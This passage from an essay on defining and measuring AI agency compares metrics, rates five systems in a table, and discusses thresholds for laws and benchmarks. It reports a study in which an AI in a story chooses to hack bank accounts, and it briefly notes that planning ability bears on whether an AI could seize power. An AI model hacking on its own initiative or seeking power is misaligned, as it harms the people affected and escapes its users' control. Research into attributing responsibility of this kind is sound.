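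Foster also leaves authority out of the definition, because authority is a relation between an agent and its principal. An agent may be able to delete a database without being authorised to do so. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly separates agency from authority. It requires five elements for agency: standing intent, perception of a situation, appraisal of what is significant, selection under constraints, and feedback with revision. A system that lacks any one of them can still hold a record of its authorisation, but the paper calls it a "delegated system", not a delegated agent.

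*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats agency as a continuum. A system shows agency by pursuing assigned goals without step-by-step instructions, acting without a human intermediary and adapting to unforeseen circumstances. Some writers use "agentic" instead of "agent" when they treat agency as a matter of degree. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) observes that "agentic" can be used more flexibly than "agent".

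Measuring these dimensions is harder than naming them. Lassiter and Bent collected metrics for each of Bent's five, and some of the metrics do not fit their headings well. Under goal-directed behaviour they list the goal completion rate:

goal completion rate = tasks completed ÷ tasks attempted × 100

Suppose a coding agent repairs eight of ten broken programs, and so does a script written for those ten faults. Both score 80%, because the metric counts only solved problems and cannot distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that applies a fixed list of corrections. Another test in the same collection comes closer to making this distinction by grading a system's purpose from 0, for purely reactive behaviour, to 4. The script would probably score 0, while level 3 requires a system to keep to its goal despite distractions.

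### Five systems and five criteria

The table applies the main criteria to the five test cases. "Probably", "probably not" and "usually" mark the contested cells.

| System | Solves problems | Provides a service | Goal-directed | Rational | Meets Bent's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Probably not | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |
| Payroll program | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
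| MYCIN | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | No |
| Go-playing network | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Coding agent | Usually | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |

A thermostat does not search for anything, though one could describe a cold room as a problem and 20 degrees as its solution. It corrects disturbances, which is a minimal kind of goal-directedness, but it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. It takes the best action available given its reading, but its single rule leaves little room for choosing well or badly.

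MYCIN's developers built it to advise physicians but never tried it on the wards, so it counts as providing a service only if being able to provide one is enough. It chose its questions based on earlier answers, but it had no way to detect whether its advice helped. Its recommendations were good given the information it had, so it acted well if a recommendation counts as an action.

A **Go-playing network** provides an opponent with a game, but it plays the same way against itself. Assuming that it wants to win predicts its moves well until the rules change. It usually picks strong moves, though it doesn't always choose the one it rates highest. It probably doesn't meet Bent's minimum, because it doesn't plan sequences of moves or retain anything between turns. The full AlphaGo program does search ahead, which Dung considers enough to show some ability to plan.

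The coding agent solves most problems people give it, but not one with a faulty test. Its choices mostly suit its goal, although it can give inconsistent answers when a question is reworded. Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case that depends on the details. This one changes files and tracks the results during a task, but it remembers nothing between tasks unless it keeps notes.

The payroll program meets both system-level criteria and none of the other three, and none of these ratings is contested. The coding agent does well on all five. The two system-level criteria alone therefore give little reason to treat the two systems differently.

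### When a law or a benchmark needs a yes or no

A profile can seem to leave open whether a system is an agent. A court has to decide whether a law on AI agents covers a certain product, and a list of four scores does not settle that. The makers of an agent benchmark likewise have to decide which systems to admit.

The usual reply is that people can set a threshold for each purpose. Using Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores, a road-safety rule might cover systems with efficacy of at least 4, which would include only the Waymo car. A rule on misleading advice might cover systems with generality of at least 3, which would include the two language models but not the car. People could tell which systems each rule covers without deciding which ones are "really" agents.

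*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale rather than proposing a new definition of agency. To be included, a system must have at least intermediate autonomy and meet other criteria for agency, impact and practicality. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) selected 22 systems using four yes-or-no conditions, such as working in several steps and being publicly available. Public availability has nothing to do with agency and would be a strange condition in a law, but it is sensible in a study because others could not reproduce research on a secret system.

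The purpose of an assessment affects which dimensions of agency matter and where the threshold should be. Dung suggests that efficacy and planning bear on whether an AI system could seize power, while the ability to reflect on one's own interests may bear on whether those interests matter morally. A single threshold would probably not suit either purpose.

Experiments can help to place a line when the purpose is to reflect how people assign responsibility. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one, the user tells it to make money by hacking. In another, the user asks only for money and the AI chooses to hack. In the third, the AI also chooses the goal. Participants rated how far the user and the AI had each caused the loss, from 0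 to 100:

| Who chose what | AI | User |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 62 | 82 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 80 | 51 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 78 | 48 |

Participants shifted responsibility to the AI once it chose the means, and letting it choose the goal as well made no significant further difference, which suggests a threshold at the choice of means. But when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking, participants held the person more responsible even if the person had only followed orders. Their judgements therefore depended on more than who chose the means and the goal, and lawmakers may not want to follow them.

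If a scale is vague, any threshold set on it is vague too. Lassiter and Bent complain that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality by the tasks a system has mastered without defining mastery. If a law applied only to systems with high autonomy, a company could exploit a vague scale by adding a button for the user to approve each important step, which most users might press without reading. The system would then nominally depend on its user for critical decisions, but it would choose its actions exactly as before.
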